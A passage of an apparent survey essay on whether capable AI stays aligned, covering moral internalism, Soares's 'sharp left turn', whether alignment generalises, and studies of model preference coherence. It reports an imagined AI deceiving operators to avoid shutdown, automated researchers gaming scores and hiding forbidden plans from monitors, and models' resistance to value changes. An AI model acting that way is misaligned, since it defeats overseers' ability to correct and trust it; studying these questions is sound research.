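Recent papers on AI are cautious too. *Against Coercion* (2026) gives humans and AI "a decent chance, and not certainty" of agreeing about values if moral realism is true. It adds that a genuinely moral AI agent would follow the true values whether or not its designers liked them. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) suggests that people and AIs might converge on some moral judgments because both can reflect, but that AIs might also develop peculiar moral frameworks because their origins are so different. Even if people and AIs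 agreed on a few claims, both could be badly mistaken.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* attributes to Olle Häggström a further argument, which links moral knowledge to motivation. It assumes that there are moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that moral internalism is true. In its strong form, internalism means that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If these assumptions hold, a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right. These premises have serious support. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, 65 percent accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 41 percent toward internalism. Fewer may accept both, because moral realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists.

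Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. Some people can teach moral philosophy very well without feeling any pull to behave morally. A strong internalist accepts that such people exist but says they aren't making genuine moral judgments. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism wouldn't rule this out, and would imply only that the superintelligence hadn't meant what it said.

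If moral knowledge requires the right motivation, a machine could be superb at prediction and planning and still lack moral knowledge. Someone could argue that such a machine would not be fully intelligent, but its abilities would be enough to make it dangerous.

### Moral sensitivity as part of intelligence

A different argument is that a mind can't easily become highly intelligent without becoming sensitive to moral concerns. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, points out that human intelligence depends heavily on cooperation. Infants learn to predict the people around them by working out what those people want and believe. By the age of three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or harmful. Railton suggests that children learn about morality with much the same abilities they use to learn about everything else. If so, removing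 an AI's moral sensitivity might damage the rest of its intelligence.

Railton finds some support for his view in psychopathy. Psychopaths tend to have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves. Some manipulative people are clever and successful, but Railton argues that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building one. In his example, self-driving cars that share what they learn would learn to drive safely much sooner than cars that each use their data to gain an advantage over the others. He expects superintelligent machines to see that people are worth more as partners than as servants, especially if the machines have worked with us throughout their development.

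In Railton's argument, an AI doesn't need human feelings to model what people want and give their aims weight in its decisions. According to the blog Practical Ethics, he also argues that people and AIs could live under a new social contract even if the AIs were not full moral agents.

Still, Dung points out that an AI could be good at moral reasoning without wanting to act on it, like the cube-making AI that could pass an ethics exam. An AI could also stop benefiting from cooperation, as agents do in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model once they can gain more by force. People need one another in ways that an AI able to copy itself might not. The evidence about psychopaths comes from human brains, in which the same developmental problem could affect both foresight and concern for others. Muehlhauser and Helm respond similarly to an earlier writer who cited the low crime rate among people with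 high IQs. They note that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ or with the human minds and societies that might explain the correlation.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions whether intelligence and goals are separate. It calls a superintelligence obsessed with paperclips highly unrealistic and observes that classical decision theory simply assumes that knowledge and values are independent. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the theory as evidence that they are independent in real minds, but it doesn't establish that intelligence and good values go together.

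Dung proposes a more direct test of whether they do. Critics would need to show that a system must have particular goals to acquire certain abilities. Reinforcement learning gives some evidence against this, because it can produce skill at almost anything that earns reward. For example, game-playing systems have become very good at collecting points by moving in circles. Turner would dispute Dung's inference from a system's reward to its goal, but the skill is clearly compatible with a pointless task. It is still unknown whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks from almost any reward. If only certain rewards would work, they might also limit the goals the system could have.

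### The record of human moral change

People's values have changed a great deal without anyone redesigning their brains. *A testable approach to AI value alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines that superintelligence had arrived in the 1800s and people had aligned it with values that permitted slavery. Few people today would call that a success. The post argues that reasoning and evidence can bring values together when goals refer to something we can discover. For instance, an AI that valued human welfare could find out that slavery was terrible for enslaved people.

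Correcting false beliefs can reduce disagreement. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a man who wants to worship Jesus and another who wants to worship Allah. If both learned that neither exists, their desires might become more alike. Opponents of slavery had to refute false claims about enslaved people, but they also had to persuade others to care about people seen as outsiders. Soares and Yudkowsky accept that a change in whom people care about can go deeper than a change of strategy or prediction, and that stories and films can permanently alter people's principles.

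Some theorists regard the widening of human moral concern as a contingent fact about human beings. Someone who already cares about their own family's suffering can come to see a stranger's suffering as similar. An AI that wants only titanium cubes has no such concern to extend. Even among people, the trend isn't universal, since a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined may simply become more dangerous. We also judge past changes by the values we have now, so any history that led to our values would look like progress to us. A moral realist can reply that some of those changes were discoveries. But we can't tell from the historical record whether a mind without human feelings would make the same discoveries.

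### Standards learned from human writing

Language models may not be as alien as the AI that bakes cheesecakes. Railton recommends that machines learn morality the way people have traditionally thought children do, by paying attention to how others respond and adapting in ways we would approve of. *Review Essay* (2025), a survey of writing on the ethics of AI, suggests that developers arguably already follow this advice when they train machine learning models. The text that models learn from is full of people regretting what they did, arguing about what they should value and trying to become better.

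*Against Coercion* also considers whether an AI could make values that evolved in humans part of its own worldview. This could happen if, as Anthropic's persona account holds, training selects a humanlike character, the Assistant. If the Assistant judges itself as a decent person would, it might notice a strange urge to build giant cheesecakes and want to be rid of it. This seriously challenges Soares and Yudkowsky's argument. They are right that the AI would have to use its own standards, but it could have learned those standards from us. Even if AIs lack all human motivational machinery by default, as they say, a model might learn to imitate what that machinery does, including self-criticism.

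A language model can describe a standard for judging goals without applying it to its own. It can explain how a monk or a gangster would judge his own desires without sharing either view. Later training could also strengthen drives that belong to no human character, and those drives might determine what the model changed about itself even while it spoke like a thoughtful person. A conversation about values may not reveal this, so we would learn more by observing what the model did when it could change itself.

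Even if an AI did inherit human standards, many of them would conflict. After careful reflection, one person decides to give most of their money to the poor, and another to devote their life to art or a religious order. An AI that learned from all these people could reflect in a recognisably human way and still reach conclusions most people would reject.

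## Do good motivations survive a large gain in capability?

Even an AI with good motives and good standards for judging them might stop acting on them once it became far more capable. Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that by default it would. He expects that some AI's abilities will eventually generalise far beyond its training, to situations very unlike those it trained in. It could then master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. He claims that its alignment with its developers' intentions would not generalise along with its abilities, and calls this the "sharp left turn".

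### Soares's claim

The claim combines three predictions, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right. One is that an AI's abilities will extend far beyond its training tasks. Soares points out that people reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. He argues that many training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so training tends to produce general skill.

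He also expects the change to be sudden. Some people told him that a slightly weaker AI would come first and its owners could stop any one AI from taking control of the future. He replied that natural selection had acted continuously and still produced humans, whose machines fly faster and higher than any other animal and carry more. The AI would not have to redesign itself to make such a jump, since humans surpassed other animals without understanding their own brains.

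Finally, Soares expects an AI's motives to lag behind its capability, because gaining general skill doesn't pull it toward the goal its developers prefer. Experience corrects false beliefs but not unwanted goals. He adds that greater skill would break some of the good behaviour instilled by training. For instance, an AI trained to accept being shut down might stop accepting it once it plans well enough to work out that it would achieve less if shut down.

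He illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind. It trains AIs in video games to pursue goals stated in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the company decides that alignment is easy. Then one system makes the sharp left turn. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because wishful thinking is a mistake whatever the system's goals are, but its training to accept shutdown fails, and it begins to deceive its operators when that helps it stay on.

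The story leaves open whether the system ever had a good motive. It may have accepted shutdown only because it had never thought of resisting, in which case new options would have exposed drives it already had. Or it may have wanted people to be able to switch it off and later reasoned its way out of this. Soares says that alignment would be "revealed to be shallow", so he seems mainly to expect that the good motive was never there. The difference matters because an ideal agent that wanted to stay under human control would have a reason to protect that goal as it became more capable.

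### What human evolution shows

Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which usually led them to do so. When people later understood reproduction, they invented contraception rather than starting to eat and have sex only to spread their genes, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. Soares uses the analogy to argue that a process can select strictly for one result and still produce a capable mind that doesn't want it.

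Contraception and sweet food fit this description well, but the old drives survived in both cases. People still enjoy sex and sugar, and inventions changed how well these drives spread their genes. The analogy supports the prediction that behaviour will stop matching the designer's purpose, but not the stronger prediction that a capable mind discards its drives.

In a reply to Soares, one reader argued that any solution to alignment would have to exploit some difference between evolution and AI training, so pointing to evolution can't show which proposed solutions will fail. Another reader noted that evolution selects behaviour directly, while some AI designs learn a model of the world and a goal separately and use both to make plans. Such an AI can test a plan in situations it has only imagined. The reader thought this would help good motives generalise, but not nearly enough to solve the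 problem.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also finds the comparison loose. He thinks a genome is more like the code engineers write before training, and a person's lifetime learning corresponds to the training itself. He replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to pass on their genes. She gave them an aversion to injury, a taste for sugar and other sensible drives, checked that these worked in Africa at the time, and left. When she returns in 2025, she finds people drinking cola, exploring video games instead of landscapes, and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

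Byrnes considers a reply he attributes to Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, that Ev should be fairly pleased, since humans are not extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets. He answers that this depends on exactly what Ev wanted, which the story doesn't specify. If people replaced their DNA with something sturdier, she might be delighted or horrified. Either way she would be surprised, and he expects AI developers to be surprised too.

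One reader of his essay stressed that people still avoid injury, although they now have to watch for cars. The reader expected an AI's aversion to killing humans to last in the same way, because almost all AI training would reinforce it. This is a good argument if training produces that aversion itself, but if training produces only an aversion to being caught, it would be dangerous for that to last.

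Unlike Ev, developers can also test a system in isolation, look inside it and correct it while it works. Byrnes doubts that testing before release can give much confidence. He says he is radically uncertain about what humanity will become, even though he has watched people all his life and can examine his own mind. He takes continuous supervision more seriously, because developers don't have to leave a system alone for 100,000 years, as Ev did with people.

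### The case that alignment generalises farther

Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope defend the opposite thesis, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. In Byrnes's summary, they argue that people usually find it much easier to know what they want than how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he firmly opposes making one. So if training can give an AI human preferences at all, those can include preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. When the AI is unsure, it can ask someone or act cautiously.

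On this view, an assistant that wanted to help people would not need new training when it became able to manipulate them. It could work out that they wouldn't want to be manipulated, and its existing motive would lead it to refrain.

Readers of Byrnes's essay gave further support for this thesis. One observed that language models learn about people from millions of personal stories, court judgments and works of philosophy, whereas Ev supplied only a few crude desires. Another argued that human drives must depend on simple signals from the senses, because DNA has room for little else. A sweetness detector on the tongue responds to cola much as it does to fruit, but someone who cares about health can tell them apart. If training could attach an AI's goals to concepts like health, those goals might hold up better in new situations.

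Soares also expects AIs to get better at moral questions as they get better at questions of every kind, but this doesn't reassure him, because an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too. The two sides can therefore agree that a capable AI will understand human values, while disagreeing about whether training will make it act on that understanding or on other motives that produced the same behaviour during training.

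Pope also disputes that the change will be sudden. Humans pass on far more of what they learn than other animals do, which might explain why they pulled ahead so fast. Language models already absorb human knowledge on a huge scale, so he sees no reason to expect a similar jump. Byrnes replies that people not only pass on ideas but also reject bad ones and keep building on good ones.

### How closely people supervise the learning

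Byrnes thinks the two theses rest on different assumptions about how independently an AI learns. If you lock some mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they will come out knowing more mathematics. They generate ideas, select the ones that make sense, and build on them. A computer can do something similar in chess, where the rules determine who has won, or in formal mathematics, where a program can check each proof. Most subjects have no such checker, so people rely on their own sense of whether an idea makes sense.

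Byrnes argues that an AI able to do all this in any field could go far beyond human knowledge. Each discovery might give it new options and concepts, and so new ways to satisfy its drives. If people followed every step, they could tell the AI what they thought of each discovery, and the optimists' argument would apply. But if the AI worked alone for a long time, its motive to help would have to survive changes that nobody had prepared it for.

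When Byrnes wrote, he thought that public models could not yet learn independently to any significant degree, because they kept little of what they worked out. People therefore stayed closely involved in the work, and he thinks many optimists wrongly assume this will continue. Some, for example, expect AIs to make alignment research ten times faster. Byrnes believes that only AIs able to learn independently could do that, and those are the AIs whose alignment is in question.

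Byrnes also considers the hope that an AI could learn independently while keeping its good motives. It would look for inventive ways to solve the problem people had given it, but not to satisfy its other drives. Soares has argued that this separation would break down because difficult research requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider its goals. Byrnes is not sure he accepts this argument, and considers the outcome neither safe by default nor doomed.

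Another hope is that developers will choose the AI's explicit goal, perhaps by strengthening a concept it has already learned, such as human flourishing. This would improve on evolution, which never made people want to spread their genes. But the goal would have to survive unlimited learning without correction, and we have no historical example of that. Byrnes says only that such plans are "not completely certain to cause human extinction".

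He is also pessimistic for a reason that doesn't depend on motives changing. He thinks government-funded research on dangerous viruses could cause a catastrophe. An AI that faithfully did what people wanted might help with that research, and it would need better judgment than theirs to talk them out of it. He mentions the possibility of giving AIs humanlike social and moral drives and then accepting whatever they come to want, much as each human generation entrusts the future to the next, but he doesn't think current training would produce such AIs by default.

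In a comment on Byrnes's essay, a reader argued that progress would be gradual because further gains require enormous amounts of computing. The reader reasoned that if each model is only 10 percent more capable than the last, methods that worked on one should usually work on the next. Byrnes answered that people today have much the same brains as people 100,000 years ago, so their abilities grew through independent learning. He added that this learning might take a couple of years to emerge in AIs and still undermine their motives. The reader accepted the distinction but expected some warning before it happened. Replying to another reader, Byrnes agreed that people would avoid this kind of failure if they continually corrected an AI that always understood the world as they did, but he doubted that its understanding would stay so similar to theirs.

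### What could settle the dispute in advance?

Both sides predict that current models will mostly behave well in familiar situations, so good behaviour there doesn't favour either side. Soares admits that most of the early evidence he expects for his view is already available, so people it hasn't convinced may stay unconvinced until it is too late. He says he could change his mind if researchers gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or if AIs passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. But he hasn't specified those levels and only hopes to recognise them when he sees them.

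Experiments can at least compare how far skills and good behaviour carry over to unfamiliar inputs. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) reports that good behaviour, including resistance to sycophancy, weakened when researchers changed the form of the inputs, while the models kept much of their competence. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) is more encouraging. Training on tasks alone led a model to do more authorised work but also to break more rules when doing so was advantageous. Safety training reduced the violations, and the improvement carried over to new wordings and to a type of spending limit that the training had not included. Because these experiments change what a finished model reads, they don't show what would happen to its motives if it spent months making discoveries of its own.

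The order in which abilities appear could also matter. The reader who questioned Soares's use of evolution asked why an AI couldn't become a superhuman scientist before it pursued goals consistently enough to resist shutdown. Even if both abilities rest on similar reasoning, they may not arrive together. Matter and energy are equivalent in physics, but people learned to produce huge amounts of energy without being able to turn it into large amounts of matter. If the gap were long, people could use these AI scientists to study the problem before it became dangerous.

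### Small steps, each tested

Developers might not have to predict the outcome of a large jump in capability if they take small steps and test each new model before building the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of this plan in which AIs do much of the testing. Each AI helps produce the evidence that its successor isn't pursuing a hidden goal. If the successor passes, it joins in testing the next one. The hope is that each gap in capability stays small enough for the existing AIs to handle.

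One danger is that small changes add up. Suppose each model gives its drive to help 1 percent less weight than its predecessor did, and the tests detect only differences of at least 5 percent. Each model then looks the same as the one before it, but after 50 successors the weight is $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$ of what it was. If the developers compared each model with the original, they would detect the change at the sixth successor. That comparison works only if the same test stays informative, and tests designed for weak models often become too easy for strong ones.

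Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about errors the tests share. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only once in 1,000 cases:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

But if all three miss the same models, perhaps because they all assume that a model can't tell when someone is testing it, the figure stays at one in 10. People could make this mistake too, but AIs that share weights and training data are especially likely to miss the same things. They also learn to produce research that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice.

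Most sciences recover from mistakes like these because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because developers might discover an error only after they had released a dangerous AI. Their argument doesn't assume that any AI sabotages the research. Smaller gains in capability still help, since they give developers more chances to catch a problem while it is minor. But developers also need reason to believe that their tests measure what will matter in the next model.

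After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits. It also found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time, which it suspects was due to better training. So repeated correction seems to have helped, although the remaining problem was more serious than the audits had shown.

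### Automated researchers and ten known failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported the results of having AIs do some of this correction. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the task of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including sycophancy, deception and power seeking. In the main experiments, five copies worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on small models with 2 to 7 billion weights, and shared the results. For each test, the score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed:

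$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

A method that raised a model from 40 to 85 out of 100 would score 0.75. Chen and colleagues combined the scores on several tests with a geometric mean, which is low if any one score is low. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3 instead of the ordinary average of 0.5, so a method couldn't do well by improving the results of only one test.

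The AIs reduced all ten failures. Anthropic estimates that they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also helped on tests the AIs had never seen, and in nearly all comparisons where another model invented new situations and talked the tested model through them. Methods developed against a single test did not generalise this way. The treatment may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Every treated model scored lower on this, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of the failures, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

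These results are evidence against the idea that training can only teach a model to pass the tests it trains on. They are weaker evidence on whether good motives survive a gain in capability. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but Chen and colleagues applied the training afresh to each larger model, rather than making a treated model more capable and checking whether it still behaved well. The result therefore shows that developers may be able to reuse a method on larger models, which is useful if they plan to increase capability in small steps.

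In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, taken before most of its usual alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is encouraging, but the difference in capability was very small, with the two models scoring 156 and 158 on a broad index. In another version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues caution that this finding does not directly apply to overall alignment, since their training and measurements covered only ten failures.

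The automated researchers themselves generated ideas, selected the best and built on them, which is a narrow version of the learning Byrnes describes. They could test which ideas worked, but they still sometimes cheated. Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI reran the same method hoping to score higher by luck, but in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from these attempts. They warn that an AI more intent on scoring well might be harder to catch, and that failures that appear only during days of independent work would take far longer to study.

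They also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That experiment would come closer to testing Soares's claim, because a single system would become more capable after its developers had trained it to behave well.

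## What do measurements across more and less capable models show?

Researchers can ask weaker and stronger models the same questions and compare the answers, though they can't yet follow one system's motives through a very large gain in capability. Several recent studies make this comparison to measure how consistent models' choices are. Omohundro expected capable systems to settle on a single utility function, and Ngo expected values to become simpler and broader. If anything like this is already happening, more capable models should make more consistent choices.

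### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this trend in 23 language models, from very small open ones to GPT‑4o. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's and a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They showed each model two of these at a time and asked which it preferred, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to estimate how often the model would choose one event over the other.

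For some pairs, a model answered "A" whichever event was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues think models do this to express indifference when they have to choose. Counting such answers as indifference made the rest of a model's choices easier to predict.

The researchers then measured preference coherence, or how closely a model's choices fit a single ranking. They looked for cycles among three events, like the ones that money pumps exploit. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The largest models produced them in less than 1 percent of triples. Part of this drop may come from models becoming more decisive as they grow, since a model with no preference among the three events will also produce cycles by chance.

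Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, they gave each event a range of possible utilities instead of a single number. The range follows a bell curve with an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which measures how widely the utilities spread. The probability that the model chooses event $x$ over event $y$ is then

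$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ converts a distance along a standard bell curve into a probability. For example, if a horse has an average utility of 1 and a kayak has 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose the horse 84 percent of the time. If both variances were 2, the fraction would be 0.5 and the model should choose the horse 69 percent of the time.

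A program adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 events, so the program concentrates on those likely to be most informative. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on choices the program had not used, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models.

Larger models also came closer to following expected utility theory when they rated gambles. Some of their preferences looked instrumental. In 20 invented scenarios, larger models tended to value a situation by what it would probably lead to, as someone might value hard work because it makes promotion more likely. The pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work make promotion less likely.

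These measurements all record what models write when asked to choose between "A" and "B", and the choice has no consequences for the model. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time. The fitted ranking therefore helps predict answers to open questions, but many answers don't follow it.

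Larger models' preference rankings also resembled one another more closely. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, the trend may mainly reflect models learning from more human writing. Drives that come from a particular developer's rewards could change differently.

### How larger models rate changes to their own values

An ideal agent normally refuses to change its goal. To test for similar resistance in language models, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's own preferences had reversed. For example, a model might slightly prefer a horse to a kayak and strongly prefer saving a dying child to receiving a kayak. It would consider one future in which it preferred the kayak to the horse, and another in which it preferred the kayak to saving the child. The researchers calculated the correlation between the size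 of each reversal and the utility the model gave it. The correlation fell as models became larger, so larger models objected more to big reversals than to small ones.

This fits Omohundro's prediction, but it has less worrying explanations. A decent person would also be horrified at the thought of one day preferring a kayak to a child's life, mainly because the child might be harmed. Larger models may have learned this reaction from people. Small models also give erratic answers, which would hide any correlation, so the trend may partly reflect larger models' greater consistency rather than a stronger attachment to particular values. Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not indicate that current models actively resist attempts to change their values.

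Other worrying preferences did not grow with scale. Models of all sizes moderately favored outcomes that gave an AI power without force. Larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force, although a few capable ones were not.

### Making an option better, one step at a time

A utility function that fits a model's choices among 500 events may not predict how the model would treat new ones, so Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the events. If you prefer a generator to a horse, for example, you should also prefer a better generator to the horse. They took events from the earlier study and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most attractive. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, people reviewed them, and GPT‑5.5 checked that each step was a real improvement. 100 of the 146 ladders passed every check.

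Ajayi and colleagues compared every version with 30 other events, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves for each model. A curve shows how often the model chose each of the seven versions over one of the other events, and it passes if it never falls as the versions improve. Rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 percent would pass, but if the fifth rate were 48 percent, the curve would fail because it would drop from 50 to 48.

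The table shows the six models tested both with and without reasoning, which lets a model work through the question in writing before it answers. It also shows how many curves had a statistically clear trend across the seven versions.

| Model | Curves that passed, without reasoning | Curves that passed, with reasoning | Clear trend, without reasoning | Clear trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
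| GPT‑5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT‑5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT‑5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM‑4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Size did not predict the results. GPT‑5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT‑5.4 Mini, both with and without reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which has no reasoning mode, passed 60 percent of curves, slightly more than GPT‑5.4 with reasoning. Within the GPT‑5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size, since Nano with reasoning beat both larger models without it. But reasoning helped Opus 4.6 and Nemotron only a little, and GLM‑4.5 did worse with it.

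Misunderstanding the ladders does not fully explain the failures. When GPT‑5.4 used reasoning to compare two versions of the same thing directly, it chose the better one 99.4 percent of the time, yet over 40 percent of its curves fell at some point. In the worst cases, the preferences form a cycle. A model might prefer an excellent generator to a good one, the good generator to a horse, and the horse to the excellent generator.

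One weakness of the pass rate is that a completely flat curve also passes. A model that would rather cure a disease than have any generator will choose the cure seven times out of seven. This is coherent, but it hardly tests whether the model keeps track of small improvements. Ajayi and colleagues note that the average curve for Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate, was notably flat. In all six models, reasoning reduced the number of curves with a clear trend. Reasoning may therefore have raised some pass rates by making models choose more firmly, without making their values better ordered.

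Consistency also varied by subject. With reasoning, models passed 89 percent of curves about life and species on average but only 39 percent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing the disagreements in the text they learned from, but the evidence comes from only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

They also guess at why Mini did better than its larger relative. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, which may smooth out some inconsistencies. Six of the 16 configurations tested belong to the GPT‑5.4 family, so the pattern may be specific to how OpenAI trained those models.

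### How both results can be true

The findings of the two studies appear to conflict on whether language models have coherent preferences. Much of the conflict comes from how much the options differ in value. Two events picked at random from a list of 500 often differ greatly, while neighbouring steps on a ladder differ only slightly.

Suppose the variances of two options add up to 1. Under the formula for fitted utilities, a model chooses the option with the higher average utility 99.9 percent of the time if the averages differ by 3, but only 54 percent of the time if they differ by 0.1. A model could therefore produce almost no cycles among events with very different utilities and still choose inconsistently between events that are close in utility. In the same way, a person may be certain that they prefer their home to a holiday, but give inconsistent answers about which of two similar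 hotels they would pay more for.

The ladder test is also strict, because a curve fails if it falls at any one of six steps. If each step held independently with probability $q$, the chance of passing would be $q^6$. A pass rate of 58.6 percent would require each step to hold about 91.5 percent of the time, and a rate of 74.3 percent would require about 95.2 percent. The steps are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows how a model that usually ranks things correctly can fail many curves. Ajayi and colleagues' results support this reading, since a curve that never fell could account for, on average, 93 percent of the variation in a model's choices.

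The studies still disagree about capability, since Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency rose with scale and Ajayi and colleagues did not. One possible explanation is that the earlier study included models with as few as half a billion weights, which may have had trouble with the questions. In the later study, even a model with 3 billion weights chose the better version in 91 percent of direct comparisons. Preference coherence may rise quickly while models are learning to understand such questions and then depend more on how developers train them. Testing this would require using ladders on the earlier study's models too.

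*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the earlier method to GPT‑5.1. Autenrieth wrote 144 teaching scenarios and had the model choose between every possible pair, ten times each. Only 0.22 percent of the triples he sampled contained a cycle. The model also took consistent positions on questions that divided the 23 education experts he consulted, including whether an AI should give students emotional support. This counts somewhat against the idea that disagreement among people makes models incoherent. However, many of the scenarios differed sharply because some followed a teaching principle and others contradicted it, so they resemble the 500 events more than the ladders. He tested only one model, so his results can't show how preferences change between generations.

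### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

A model can also be inconsistent in how it fails. For example, an assistant might praise a bad business plan every time, which is a consistent mistake, or sometimes praise it and sometimes harshly criticise it, which is an inconsistent one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how the balance between these two kinds of mistake changes in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a research programme run by Anthropic.

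They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and compared its answers with the correct one. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Together they make up the error:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

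Suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its error is 0.40 and its error-incoherence is 0.25. A better model has a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.05, so its error is 0.10 and its error-incoherence is 0.50. The better model is more accurate and its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is twice as high because its squared bias is a sixth of the first model's, while its variance is half.

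Error-incoherence is different from preference incoherence. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still make random arithmetic errors, or it could have cyclic preferences and repeat the same cycle every time.

### Longer reasoning, larger models and harder tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3‑mini and o4‑mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from the first half of 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model feels about being shut down. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers almost every time it responded to a question about being disconnected.

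Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning and, in software repair, with the number of actions it took. Question difficulty could explain this, since hard questions might both need more reasoning and produce more scattered answers, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

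When the researchers raised the limit on reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, so letting a model think for longer does not necessarily make it less consistent. Perhaps a model reasons for an unusually long time when it has already gone wrong, whereas a higher limit gives it more chance to find and correct mistakes. This would fit Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning often helps, since they compared models with and without reasoning, not long and short attempts.

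Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on questions of every difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed about the same or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Results for Gemma 3 and Llama 3 were mostly similar, but Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased, so most of the remaining error was inconsistent. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

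Some of the increase with size may be simple arithmetic. Suppose a model's program passes a particular software test with probability $p$. Its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so its error-incoherence is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2 + p(1-p)} = p$$

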